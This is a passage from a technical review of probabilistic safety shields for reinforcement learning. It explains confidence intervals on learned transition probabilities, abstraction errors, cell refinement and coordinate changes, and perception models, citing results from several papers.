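Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use Hoeffding's inequality instead. Their interval extends √(ln(2/τ) / 2n) to each side of the estimate. This distance is easier to compute, but it is the same for rare and common events. With 100 flights, it is 13.6 percentage points. To get the upper limit below 1%, a designer needs 368 clean flights with Clopper-Pearson and about 18,400 with Hoeffding. Galesloot and colleagues chose the inequality for its simplicity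 and note that other methods may give tighter intervals.

### From one interval to a whole model

A shield relies on every interval containing its true value. With 10,000 intervals at 95% confidence, we should expect up to 500 to miss. By the union bound, if each of ψ intervals misses with probability at most τ, the probability that at least one misses is at most ψτ. The designer therefore sets τ to 0.05/ψ to be 95% confident in the whole model.

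One of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' test environments is a grid with 225 squares and five actions. If any square might lead to any other, there are 225 × 225 × 5, or about 253,000, possible transitions, and each interval may have only a 2 in 10 million chance of missing the true probability. After 100 clean trials, the upper limit on a transition's probability is then 15% instead of 3.6%.

However, the number of trials needed grows only with the logarithm of ψ. About 1,600 clean trials bring the limit below 1%, roughly four times as many as for a single interval. Repeating them for each of the 1,125 pairs of a square and an action increases the number more, to 1.8 million trials.

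### Transitions that never appear in the data

The upper limit on the probability of a transition that never occurred stays above zero, however many trials there are. The worst-case calculation therefore assumes that the agent can move from any square straight to an unsafe one with a small probability, even if the two are at opposite ends of the grid. This makes the shield far too cautious over a long run. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues consider two assumptions that solve the problem.

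The designer can assume a known transition graph, which specifies which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The program then estimates probabilities only for those transitions. Galesloot and colleagues also make this assumption. It is reasonable for a grid world in which agents move one square at a time, but if the graph lacks a transition that the real system can make, more data will not add it.

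Alternatively, the designer can assume a minimum probability for every possible transition. Suppose this minimum is 5%, and 100 trials of an action all led to the same state. The interval's lower limit for that transition is 96.4%, which leaves at most 3.6% for any other. This is below the minimum, so no other transition can exist unless the interval is wrong. With a minimum of 1%, ruling out other transitions in this way takes 368 trials.

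The data cannot confirm either assumption. If a gust strikes once in a million flights, a few thousand flights will probably not include one, and a model built on the assumption that every possible outcome has a probability of at least 1% will leave it out.

### Four shields compared

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested how much these precautions cost. They compared four shields that all give the agent a risk budget but get their probabilities in different ways:

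- The "known MDP" shield uses the true probabilities.
- The "frequency" shield uses the estimates *k*/*n* as if they were exact.
- The "known graph" shield uses Clopper-Pearson intervals and the true transition graph.
- The "unknown graph" shield uses the intervals and a minimum probability.

The experiments used a simulator to draw between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair, and set the overall confidence of the robust models at 95%. The six tasks were two variants each of Media Streaming, Color Bomb Gridworld and Pacman.

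| Task | Safety requirement | Required probability | States in the shield's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media Streaming | use the fast download setting at most 50 times | 50% | 1,040 |
| Media Streaming, alternative | keep a randomly changing danger level at 20 or below | 50% | 2,222 |
| Color Bomb | never enter a square with a bomb | 50% | 225 |
| Color Bomb, second variant | after a bomb, reach a medic within 10 steps and stay for another step | 99% | 4,950 |
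| Pacman | never meet the ghost | 95% | 4,624 |
| Slippery Pacman | never meet the ghost, though 10% of moves go wrong | 50% | 4,624 |

The frequency shield often missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes, even where it earned a high reward, as in Pacman. Both robust shields met the requirement whenever they could be built. They earned less reward when data were scarce, and approached the known-MDP shield as the samples increased. In Slippery Pacman, the smallest samples left the intervals so wide that no strategy provably met the 50% requirement, so no robust shield could be built. The unknown-graph shield also needed a minimum number of samples to establish which transitions exist.

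The frequency shield's failures are good evidence that the problem matters in practice. The robust shields' successes are weaker evidence, because each safety figure comes from only 15 test episodes for each of three random seeds. Even 45 episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 7.9% by the formula above, so they cannot confirm a 95% or 99% requirement, and the case for the robust shields rests mainly on the proof.

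A designer often can't sample every state and action, especially the dangerous ones. Galesloot and colleagues therefore start from a fixed set of recordings made under an existing policy, so actions that policy rarely took get wide intervals. They used the shield to restrict two algorithms that compute an improved policy from the recordings, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The shield helped most when data were scarce. In a Pacman-like maze with 118,000 states, the worst 1% of runs with the shield earned more reward on average than the typical run without it, at every dataset size. When the task was to cross a frozen lake, small datasets led to policies that avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

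The proof assumes that every state has at least one action whose worst-case risk is below the limit. If a state has no such action, the program permits the least risky actions, and the guarantee no longer applies. This is most likely with small datasets, because they give the widest intervals.

### What the confidence level does not cover

The 95% refers to sampling error, meaning the chance that the recorded trials were unrepresentative. It does not cover a badly chosen abstraction map. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that whenever the map gives two concrete states the same abstract state, those states satisfy three conditions:

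- They have the same safety labels.
- They offer the same actions.
- Each action leads to the next abstract states with the same probabilities from both.

This is a probabilistic version of bisimulation, and it is much stricter than the condition for an over-approximation. The Pacman map meets this stricter condition because the coins do not affect how Pacman or the ghost moves. The shield's model can therefore ignore the coins, which have up to 2^28 arrangements in the full game for each position of Pacman and the ghost. If the ghost sped up when few coins were left, the same map would violate the third condition.

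The cart's 1 m cells violate it badly when "go" has a random error, because the risk of entering cell 3 rises from about 2% to nearly 100% across cell 2. If an engineer starts all 20,000 trials at the 2 m mark, the 95% interval runs from about 2.1% to 2.5%, and a shield with a 5% risk limit permits "go" throughout the cell, including at 2.9 m. More trials from the same mark would narrow the interval, but they would still measure only the risk at 2 m.

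The proof that the shield's reward approaches the best possible also requires that the history of abstract states and actions determines the full history. Pacman meets this condition because the route taken determines which coins are left. The alternative Media Streaming task does not, because its shield ignores a data buffer whose level changes at random. The safety proof still applies there, since the buffer does not affect the danger level.

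### Learning continuous dynamics

For continuous systems, the intervals have to cover differences between states in the same cell as well as sampling error. Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, do this by learning a continuous function *f* that predicts the next state, then dividing the state space into cells.

They use Gaussian process regression, which predicts the value of a function at a new point from its values at similar points and also returns a measure of uncertainty, σ, that is larger far from the data. In deep kernel learning, a neural network transforms the points before the program compares them, which can make the predictions more accurate. For each variable, the prediction error at a state *x* is at most

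ε(x) = σ(x) · √(B² − γ) + √(½ λ(x) ln(2/δ)),

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The program computes γ from the data and λ from the data and the largest possible disturbance. *B* is a limit on how irregular *f* can be, and the designer has to supply it. It plays much the same role as the minimum probability in the counting method, because if *B* is too small, the error bounds are too narrow.

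The program then turns the predictions into an interval MDP:

1. For each cell and action, it encloses all the predicted next states, treating each part of the disturbance's range separately.
2. For the upper limit on a transition, it expands the target cell by ε and counts every part of the disturbance for which the enclosure touches the expanded cell.
3. For the lower limit, it shrinks the target cell by ε and counts only the parts for which the enclosure lies entirely inside.
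4. It widens both limits to allow for the chance that the error bound fails.

The shield repeatedly removes actions until the worst-case risk stays below the limit, however the agent chooses among the actions that remain. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe this shield as sound but overly conservative, because it fixes one set of permitted actions per state and has no risk budget.

Reed and Lahijanian tested the method on a simulated satellite with six state variables, 35 actions and 125,000 data points per mode of operation. The model had 51,450 states and took 17 hours to build, while computing the shield took less than five minutes. The shield had to keep the risk of failure over the next two one-minute steps below 5%. In 20.4% of the states, no action provably met this requirement. When they simulated 1,000 satellites acting at random for ten orbits, all of them failed without the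 shield and none failed with it.

The guarantee is much weaker than this result. It limits the chance of failure to 5% in each two-minute window, which would still allow almost certain failure over ten low orbits, or about 900 minutes. When Reed and Lahijanian required the satellite to stay safe forever, the program found no safe action in any state. They suspect that their choice of variables caused this, since the model records how fast the satellite's reaction wheels spin but not in which direction.

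If the equations of motion are known and only the disturbance is unknown, the designer can avoid the union bound. *Data-Driven Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Nonlinear Disturbances* (Gracia, Boskos and colleagues, 2024) learns one set of possible distributions for the disturbance and uses it for every cell. The set contains all distributions within a certain distance of the recorded samples. A disturbance recorded anywhere then improves the whole model, and the confidence does not depend on the number of cells, whereas with separate intervals, dividing the space more finely can make the model less certain. In a pendulum task with 40,000 cells, the average gap between the upper and lower bounds on the probability of success was 74 percentage points with 10,000 samples, 8 points with 100,000 and zero with a million.

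### Learning while the agent acts

A shield can also start with little information about the dynamics and improve as the agent collects data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) starts with a known transition graph and re-estimates the transition probabilities every 1,000 episodes. Its default intervals for these probabilities need less data than Hoeffding's but are not guaranteed for a finite sample. Even with guaranteed intervals, a designer who rebuilds the model ten times has to divide the allowed error among the ten models.

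The shield controls which data the agent can collect. If it blocks an action because the interval is wide, the agent never tries the action and the interval stays wide. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent take a random action on 5% of its steps, whether or not the shield permits it. This improves the estimates but gives up strict safety during training.

In a task where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, the final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes without a shield and in 3.9% with the adaptive shield. But worst-case estimates did not always produce safer policies. In an aircraft task, the agent found a mediocre route early and used it often, so the intervals for that route became narrow while those for better routes stayed wide. The shield then kept the agent on the mediocre route. Updating the shield every 250 episodes gave a final collision risk of 12.9%,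 compared with 7.0% for updates every 2,000 episodes, which is consistent with the idea that early updates can lock in a poor route.

Brorholt and colleagues also tried an optimistic shield that assumes the best probabilities in each interval. It lets the agent explore more, but it permits untested actions until the data show they are dangerous.

### Building the states from experience

All these methods need a list of abstract states, but automata learning constructs the states from recorded sequences of actions and outcomes. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) uses a program that starts with a tree containing a separate branch for every history the agent has experienced. The program then merges two points in the tree if their recorded futures are compatible. For example, a robot may have reached the same corner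 by two routes, but tried a move that hit a wall after only one of them. Once the program merges the ends of the two routes, the shield blocks that move after either route.

Early in training, the program has too little evidence to tell different situations apart and may merge them wrongly. Waga and colleagues therefore let it merge two situations only if they share a sufficiently long recorded future. They also treat unexplored transitions as safe, because otherwise the shield would block almost everything at first. The learned model can therefore omit dangerous transitions, and the proof of safety applies only in the limit, once the agent has explored every permitted action in sufficiently long episodes. The proof also requires the environment to be deterministic apart from disturbances that the shield can observe.

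The shield reduced the number of training episodes with undesired behaviour in all seven tasks, by 77% in a car-racing game but only by 20% (from 6,996 to 5,623) in a grid world with another moving robot. In the grid world, the final controllers were safe in 73% of test episodes, compared with 80% for controllers trained without a shield. Waga and colleagues think the shield generalised too far and blocked useful exploration.

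*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) applies automata learning to random environments. The program removes details that do not matter for safety from the agent's histories, learns an MDP from what remains, and builds a new shield after each batch of data. The MDP's probabilities approach the true ones as data accumulate, but only for the details the designer chose to keep.

### Learned latent models

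Some shields replace the finite model with a neural network. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) uses DreamerV3, which learns to compress camera images into a latent state (a list of numbers) and to predict how that state will change. The shield simulates many futures in the learned model and overrides the agent if too many are unsafe.

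The shield needs (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ) simulated futures to estimate the risk to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, or about 1,060 for an error of 10 percentage points and 99% confidence. But the theorem assumes that the network's predictions are already close to the true probabilities in every state, and running more simulations cannot establish this. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that such shields generally have no guarantee for a finite amount of data.

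They can still reduce harm in tasks without a usable list of states. In a simulated navigation task with camera input, Goodall and Belardinelli's simplest version averaged 9,354 safety violations over a million training steps, compared with 24,996 for a version of DreamerV3 that relied on penalties.

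## What information does the finite model lose, and how can it be recovered?

The cart's finite model omits only the cart's exact position within a 1 m cell. As a result, the shield blocks safe moves, the model includes impossible runs, and transition probabilities depend on the past.

### Position within a cell

The shield blocks "go" everywhere in cell 2, although the move is safe from any position below 2.4 m. Because of the lost information, the cart cannot use "go" on a 40 cm stretch of track where it would be safe.

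### Runs that only the model can make

A model can allow impossible sequences of transitions even when each transition is possible on its own. One example is the spurious run in which the cart takes "go" forever without leaving cell 0. A real cart can stay in cell 0 for one "go", but it then stops at 0.6 m or further, so the next "go" must take it into cell 1.

That run only prevents a proof of progress, but in other systems spurious runs can leave no safe cells at all. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a point that circles the origin at a constant distance, with a round obstacle in the middle. A point that starts outside the obstacle never hits it. But on a grid of cells one unit wide, each cell near the obstacle contains some position from which the next step ends in an unsafe cell. The program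 removes those cells, then the cells that can lead to them, and continues until no cells remain.

As with the DC-DC converter on its coarsest grid, each of these moves is possible from somewhere in the cell, but the point cannot make them all in a row.

### Probabilities that depend on the past

A process has the Markov property if the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The real cart has this property because its position determines what "go" will do, but the sequence of cells lacks it.

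Suppose the cart is equally likely to be anywhere in cell 2. "Go" takes it into the forbidden stretch from 60% of these positions. If the cart survives, it must have started below 2.4 m, so it is now between 2.6 and 3 m and a second "go" is certain to fail. A memoryless model built from the first step assigns the same 60% risk to the second, so it puts the chance of surviving both moves at 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, when the true chance is zero.

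Other routes into cell 2 give other probabilities. In the table, the cart starts at a random position in the cell named.

| Route to the current position | Where in cell 2 the cart can be | Chance that the next "go" fails |
|---|---|---|
| started in cell 1, one "go" into cell 2 | 2.0 to 2.6 m | 33% |
| started in cell 1, one "go" within it, one into cell 2 | 2.2 to 2.6 m | 50% |
| started in cell 2 | 2.0 to 3.0 m | 60% |
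| started in cell 2, one "go" within it | 2.6 to 3.0 m | 100% |

An interval MDP remains valid here, because its interval for this transition runs from 0 to 100% and includes every row. But an interval that wide adds no information to the list of possible next cells. An ordinary MDP has to use a single probability, which will be too low for some routes and too high for others.

*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) defines an abstract MDP by giving each concrete state in a group a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and taking the weighted average of the states' transition probabilities. Different weights produce different MDPs from the same abstraction map. In cell 2, "go" never fails if all the weight is on positions below 2.4 m and always fails if it is all on positions above. Other weights can give any failure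 probability in between, and the map gives no reason to prefer one.

The same problem occurs when motion is random. *Memory-dependent abstractions of stochastic systems through the lens of transfer operators* (Banse, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2025) describes a point that moves around a circle by a quarter turn plus a small random amount at each step. The point can move from region A₂ to region A₁, but not if it was in A₁ immediately before entering A₂. Knowing the previous region as well as the current one therefore rules out a move that the current region alone would allow.

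The resulting errors add up over time. *Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes* (Zacchia Lun, Wheatley and colleagues, 2018) studies systems without actions in which one representative stands for each group of states. If the representative's transition probabilities differ from those of the other states by at most ε, the error in the probability of any sequence of labels over *k* steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^*k*. The paper reduces ε by allowing the representative to be an invented state instead of a member of the group. For example, if a group's two states have a 10% and an 18% chance of moving to the unsafe group, either would misrepresent the other by 8 percentage points, while an invented state with a 14% chance differs from each by only 4. Over ten steps, this lowers the bound from 57% to 34%, which is still far too high for most safety requirements.

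### Why estimates depend on how the agent behaved

A designer who estimates the probabilities from recorded runs is weighting each position by how often the recorded agent acted from it, usually without realizing this.

Suppose two engineers keep accurate records of the same cart. The first always starts it at 0.1 m and repeats "go" until it fails. The cart stops at 0.7, 1.3, 1.9 and 2.5 m, and the next "go" fails, so in these records "go" fails every time in cell 2. The second engineer starts the cart at 0.3 m and stops after one "go" in cell 2. The cart passes through 0.9, 1.5 and 2.1 m and ends safely at 2.7 m, so "go" never fails in the second engineer's records.

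The shield also changes how the agent behaves. If a designer collects data from an unshielded agent and then attaches a shield, the agent will reach each cell by different routes, so the probabilities estimated from that data may no longer apply.

Data from a running agent can also violate the assumption of independent trials behind the usual formulas for confidence intervals, because the result of one trial can determine where in the cell the next one starts (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022, *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*). In their example, cell A contains the concrete states 1 and 2. From state 1, the system moves to B with a probability of 60% and otherwise to C. From state 2, it moves to B with a probability of 40% and otherwise to C. B always leads back to state 1 and C to state 2.

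If the system starts in state 1, its first departure from A leads to B 60% of the time and its second 52% of the time. If the two departures were independent, both would lead to B 31.2% of the time (0.6 × 0.52). The true figure is 36%, because a move to B returns the system to state 1, from which B is more likely.

Starre and colleagues replaced the usual formula with one that still holds under this kind of dependence but requires about four times as much data. Suppose a model has four abstract states, and the designer wants 95% confidence that the errors in the estimated probabilities for an action add up to at most 0.1. The designer would need about 1,100 samples if the trials were independent and about 4,600 if they were dependent.

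Even then, the estimate is close only to the average over the positions the agent visited. To turn this into a performance guarantee, Starre and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities of states in the same group differ by at most a small amount, η. Their bound on the lost reward grows with the number of abstract states, with η and roughly with the square of the number of steps. With 100 abstract states, 20 steps and at most 1 point of reward per step, an η of just 0.04 percentage points makes the bound larger than the total reward available. The theorem proves that learning from abstract states can work, but its bound is too loose to help in choosing a grid.

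### What the loss costs in reward

Suppose the cart earns reward for distance and starts at a random point in the first 60 cm. The shield stops it between 2 and 2.6 m. In two thirds of cases, the cart stops below 2.4 m and could have made another safe move.

The loss in performance was much larger in one of Brorholt and colleagues' experiments, where a simulated satellite has to reach randomly placed targets without hitting obstacles or straying too far from the centre. An agent trained under a shield built on an ordinary grid scored 0.786, compared with 1.499 under a shield built in better-suited coordinates. An agent with no shield, which was free to hit the obstacles, scored 1.123. Since an agent can be safe and still outscore the unshielded one, the ordinary grid's low score reflects the poor abstraction and not simply the need to stay safe.

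Reward can also fall when the model represents safety exactly. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their risk-budget shield allows nearly the best safe performance, but the proof applies only if the abstract history determines the full history, a property they call "conditionally deterministic".

An example shows why they need this condition. Suppose one parcel in ten is urgent, and the delivery drone learns after take-off whether its parcel is urgent. A shortcut saves time but has a 10% chance of causing a crash, while the normal route carries no risk. The total risk must not exceed 1%. A drone that takes the shortcut for all urgent parcels and no others has a total risk of 10% × 10% = 1%.

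The shield's model leaves out urgency because it has no effect on crashes. Urgent and non-urgent parcels therefore share the same abstract history, and the shield must keep the risk after that history within 1%. It lets the agent choose the shortcut with at most 10% probability, even when the parcel is urgent. The agent stays safe but gets only a tenth of the possible benefit. If the model included urgency, the agent could take a 10% risk on urgent deliveries and none on the others. A variable that is irrelevant to safety can be worth including, though this one would double the number of states.

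### Making all the cells smaller

A finer grid can recover lost information. How much it helps with the cart depends on where the new boundaries fall.

| Cell width | Cells before the 3 m mark | "Go" permitted below | Safe stretch still blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 3 | 2 m | 40 cm |
| 0.5 m | 6 | 2 m | 40 cm |
| 0.25 m | 12 | 2.25 m | 15 cm |
| 0.2 m | 15 | 2.4 m | none |
| 0.125 m | 24 | 2.375 m | 2.5 cm |

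Halving the cells to 0.5 m does not improve the shield, because the cell from 2 to 2.5 m still contains positions from which "go" fails. Cells of 0.2 m recover all the lost information. They have a boundary at exactly 2.4 m, and "go" moves each cell exactly onto another because 0.6 m is three cell widths. This also removes the impossible runs and the false probabilities. Cells of 0.125 m are smaller but slightly worse, because repeatedly halving the original cells brings a boundary closer to 2.4 m without ever placing one there.

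On a single track, 15 cells are easy to handle. With six variables, making cells a fifth as wide in every dimension multiplies their number by 5⁶, or about 16,000, and most of them are in places where the extra precision changes no decision.

### Splitting cells where a proof fails

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which Edmund Clarke, Orna Grumberg and three co-authors introduced in 2000, adds detail only where a failed proof shows that it is needed. It works as follows:

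1. Check the specification on a coarse over-approximation. If it holds there, it holds for the real system.
2. If it fails, take a run of the model that violates it.
3. Replay this run on the real system. Start with all the concrete states in the run's first cell and keep only those that can follow each step.
4. If some states remain at the end, the violation is real.
5. If none remain, the run is spurious. Find the cell where the replay stopped, and split it so that the states the replay reached are separate from those that could have continued.
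6. Rebuild the affected transitions and check again.

A cart that starts anywhere in cell 0, takes "go" three times and then stays put can never reach 2.8 m, so it is safe. But the four-cell model still contains the run 0, 1, 2, 3.

In the replay, the carts that reach cell 1 on the first move are between 1 and 1.6 m. Those that reach cell 2 on the second move are between 2 and 2.2 m. None of them can enter cell 3 on the third move, because a cart must start that move at 2.4 m or more to get there. The program therefore splits cell 2, for example at 2.4 m.

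The new model still contains a violation, in which the cart moves from cell 1 directly into the part of cell 2 beyond 2.4 m and then into cell 3. The replay stops in cell 1, because every position it reaches there is below 1.6 m and the next move requires the cart to be at 1.8 m or beyond. Splitting cell 1 at 1.8 m removes every three-move run to cell 3, and the proof succeeds with six cells.

The first split also fixes the shield, which now permits every safe "go". From the cell between 2 and 2.4 m, "go" leads only to the cell between 2.4 and 3 m, where the cart can stay. This requires four cells before the 3 m mark, compared with 15 in the uniform grid.

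This method is harder to apply directly to shields. In ordinary model checking, a single bad run refutes the specification. A counterexample showing that a shield cannot keep a system safe must contain a bad outcome for every action the agent might choose, then for every action it might choose next, and so on. Meyer and Dimarogonas point out that such counterexamples are trees, which makes them much harder to use for deciding what to split.

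In a continuous system, if the program's enclosure of the reachable states is slightly too large, some states may appear to survive the replay of a spurious run. Repeated splitting may also never end, because a continuous system, unlike a finite one, does not limit how far the cells can be divided.

Meyer and Dimarogonas refine their model without counterexamples. Their specification is a list of cells that the system must visit in order. The program works backwards from the end of the list. For each cell, it finds the parts from which some control input is certain to lead to a suitable part of the next cell, and it splits cells that are too coarse for this. To limit the number of cells, they divide large systems into smaller parts and refine a model of each. They demonstrate the method on temperature control in an eight-room building.

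### Coordinates that follow the motion

A grid can also be poor because its cell boundaries don't line up with the system's motion. If we match the cell length to the cart's 0.6 m step, "go" takes each cell exactly onto the next, and the 3 m mark falls on a boundary. Five cells before that mark are then enough to recover everything, compared with 15 on the grid of 0.2 m cells.

Brorholt and colleagues apply the same idea to systems with two variables. For the circling point, they replace the coordinates *x* and *y* with an angle and a distance from the centre. The distance never changes, so no cell outside the obstacle leads to a cell that touches it. The program left no safe cells on the original grid, but on the new one it removes only the cells it marked at the start.

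To find the successors of a cell in the new coordinates, the program converts the cell back to the original coordinates, applies the known dynamics and converts the result to the new coordinates. At run time, the shield converts each measurement to the new coordinates before looking it up. Brorholt and colleagues prove that the shield is as sound as one built directly in the original coordinates. But they found successors by sampling, so the shields they built could lack some transitions.

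For the bouncing ball, they replaced height with mechanical energy,

E = mgp + ½mv²,

where *m* is the ball's mass, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, *p* its height and *v* its velocity. Energy stays constant while the ball is in free flight, whereas height and velocity keep changing. Energy alone would not be enough, since a hit works only above 4 m, so they kept velocity as the other coordinate.

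The third task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, for which they knew of no useful constant quantity. They first computed a rough shield on a 20 by 20 grid, looking only three steps ahead. They then fitted a cubic curve midway between the boundaries where the permitted actions change, and measured the pole's angular velocity relative to that curve. This straightened the boundaries, so a rectangular grid could follow them.

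| Task | Cells, original coordinates | Cells, new coordinates | Time to build, new coordinates | Decision-tree nodes, original and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 176,400 | 27,300 | 10 s | 4,913 and 544 |
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 | 650 | 1.3 s | 940 and 49 |
| Pole on a cart | 900 | 400 | 0.24 s | 99 and 32 |

The satellite's shield took 2 minutes and 41 seconds to compute in the original coordinates. For the ball, Brorholt and colleagues compare 1.3 seconds with 19 minutes. The 19-minute figure matches their 2023 time for a grid of 3.6 million cells, so the comparison probably overstates the gain over the grid in the table. They also chose the grid sizes by eye so that the plotted shields looked alike. Neither point changes the conclusion, because the reduction for the ball is so large.

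The main difficulty is finding suitable coordinates, and a plausible choice can fail completely. With energy and height as the ball's coordinates, the program classified every cell as unsafe. Those two numbers give the ball's speed but not whether it is moving up or down, so each cell mixed rising states with falling ones. The satellite example still needed a fairly fine grid because most of its small obstacles do not line up with circles around the centre.

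### Remembering earlier cells

Another remedy is to keep the cells and add recent history to the abstract state, because the cart's history contains some of the information that its current cell lacks. If the model stores the previous cell and action, it can distinguish a cart that has just taken "go" and stayed in cell 2 from one that started there. The first cart is certain to fail on its next "go". Storing this history also removes the endless run in cell 0, because a cart that has just taken "go" and stayed in cell 0 must leave it on the next "go".

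Recording the cart's previous cell recovers only part of the lost information. A cart that came from cell 1 on its last move can be anywhere from 2 to 2.6 m, so the shield still has to block "go". If the model also records that the cart was in cell 0 one move earlier, the cart must be between 2 and 2.2 m, and the shield can permit another "go".

Uneventful steps can push useful history out of a fixed-length memory. Suppose the cart takes "go" within cell 2 and then stays for one step. A model that stores only the last move now holds "stay in cell 2", which gives no information about where in the cell the cart is.

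In a deterministic system, adding memory can have the same effect as splitting cells. For example, dividing cell 2 into the positions from which "go" stays in the cell and those from which it leaves gives the split at 2.4 m again. Banse and colleagues explain that this kind of division fails for random systems, where the same position can lead to either result. They instead estimate the probability of each next cell given the last ℓ cells. With *n* cells, this requires up to *n*^(ℓ+1) probabilities, so a model with 1,000 cells and a memory of two could need a billion.

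One study tested whether a model of fixed size predicts better with memory or with smaller cells. One model had 729 cells and predicted the next cell from the current one, while the other had 81 cells and used both the current and previous cells. Each contained 531,441 probabilities. For a random system with two variables, the model with memory predicted the distribution of future states more accurately. However, the study estimated both sets of probabilities from a single run of 100,000 steps, far fewer than the number of probabilities, so sampling error may explain part of the difference.

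The length of the memory can vary across a model. *Data-driven memory-dependent abstractions of dynamical systems* (2022) uses the last ℓ observations as the state throughout. *Data-driven memory-dependent abstractions of dynamical systems via a Cantor-Kantorovich metric* (2024) lets the length vary, so that a model can store long histories only where they help. If the samples represent the system's behaviour reliably, this model contains every finite sequence of observations that the real system can produce. A shield needs a model with no missing behaviour, but the model must also include the effects of each action, and both papers model systems without actions.

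Banse and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the distance between their model's predictions and the true distribution. This distance is never more than 1, but the limit often exceeds 1, so it does not yet usefully guarantee the improvement they measured.

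## How does a shield decide when it cannot see the true state?

The cart's shield works without the exact position because the abstraction map discards it. In many systems, the sensors do not reliably identify even the abstract state, so the shield cannot simply look up the permitted actions.

If the sensor's error has a known limit, the shield only has to restrict the agent to actions allowed in every cell consistent with the reading. But a neural network that estimates position from camera images has no such limit, because it can be badly wrong about any image. The shield then needs a model of which mistakes the network makes and how often.

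The standard framework for this is the partially observable MDP (POMDP), an MDP whose state is hidden. After each action, the agent receives an observation *o* with probability Z(o | s), where *s* is the true state. If the observation is the network's output rather than the image, Z is a table with one row per state and one column per possible output.

### Reducing a camera to a table

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. It takes an image of 360 by 200 pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle of its heading. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) turns this system into a finite model with 16 states. Fifteen of them combine one of five classes of lateral position with one of three classes of heading. The 16th is failure,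 when the aircraft is more than 8 m from the line or has turned more than 35 degrees away from it.

Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and network with a confusion matrix, so they did not need to describe every image the camera might take from a given position, in any light and weather. The matrix records how often the network reports each class for images of each true class. Dividing each row by its total gives the probabilities Z(o | s). The table shows the result for lateral position, from 11,108 labelled images.

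| True position | Images | Reported far left | Left | Centre | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 398 | 25.4% | 36.4% | 38.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Left | 2,693 | 0.4% | 36.8% | 62.6% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Centre | 4,084 | 0 | 1.0% | 84.2% | 14.8% | 0 |
| Right | 3,304 | 0 | 0.1% | 33.9% | 65.8% | 0.2% |
| Far right | 629 | 0 | 0 | 24.0% | 40.4% | 35.6% |

The network is most accurate when the aircraft is at the centre, where accuracy matters least. Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute this to its training images, most of which showed an aircraft following the line. The network also correctly classifies 95.7% of leftward headings but only 51.6% of rightward ones, and it misclassifies 10.7% of rightward headings as leftward.

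These errors matter because the controller acts on them. In the model, an aircraft that is far right and pointing right fails unless it turns left immediately. Multiplying the position and heading probabilities gives about a 20% chance that the model's controller does something else. In the mirror-image situation on the left, the chance is 1.6%. This calculation assumes, as the model does, that errors in position and heading are independent. A single table for both would be more precise, but the same images would have to be divided among its 15 rows.

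Rejecting doubtful images can improve the table. Păsăreanu and colleagues extracted rules from the network's internal activity to predict when it would be wrong, and 82.1% of the images passed this check. Among those, accuracy rose from 70% to 76% for heading and from 62% to 66% for position. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of consecutive failures. With a limit of ten, the model gives an abort a very low probability because it treats each new image as an independent draw. But if low sun spoils one image, it will probably spoil the next nine too.

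### Making the table conservative

The entries in the table are frequency estimates, so they need the same precautions as learned transition probabilities. The network classified 152 of the 398 far-left images as "centre", and the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for that error rate runs from about 33% to 43%. It classified none of them as "right", but the interval for that error still reaches 0.9%. When Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the whole system's risk, they left out errors that had never occurred in the data. Even so, the calculation could not go beyond four steps within two hours.

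Accuracy can also vary within a cell, which causes an error that more samples don't remove. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies a car that brakes when its camera detects an obstacle. In the paper's simulated sensor, the chance of detection is 62% at 30 m and 38% at 40 m. If a single cell covers this range, the average detection rate is about 50%. With enough data, the confidence interval narrows around that average and excludes the true rates at both ends of the cell.

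Their remedy has three steps:

1. Divide the distances into cells, and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection rate in each.
2. Fit a smooth curve to all the data, and measure how much it changes across each cell.
3. Widen the cell's interval by that amount in both directions.

In the example, the curve changes by 24 percentage points, so the interval becomes roughly 26% to 74%. This interval is about twice as wide as necessary because the method doesn't assume that the average lies in the middle of the range. Larger cells need more widening, but smaller cells contain less data, so their intervals start out wider.

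Cleaveland and colleagues tested this in the driving simulator CARLA with YOLO11, a widely used object detector. The car approached a stationary vehicle from 50 m away at 20 m/s and crashed in 330 of 500 runs. They checked whether each model's predicted range for the probability of safety contained the true value. A model built from frequency estimates failed this test at every cell size. Confidence intervals alone passed only when the cells were small, while the widened intervals passed at every size. The proof assumes that the fitted curve changes at least as much across each cell as the true detection rate does. The data cannot guarantee this, because a reflection, for example, could blind the camera at one particular distance.

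### Predicting a set of states

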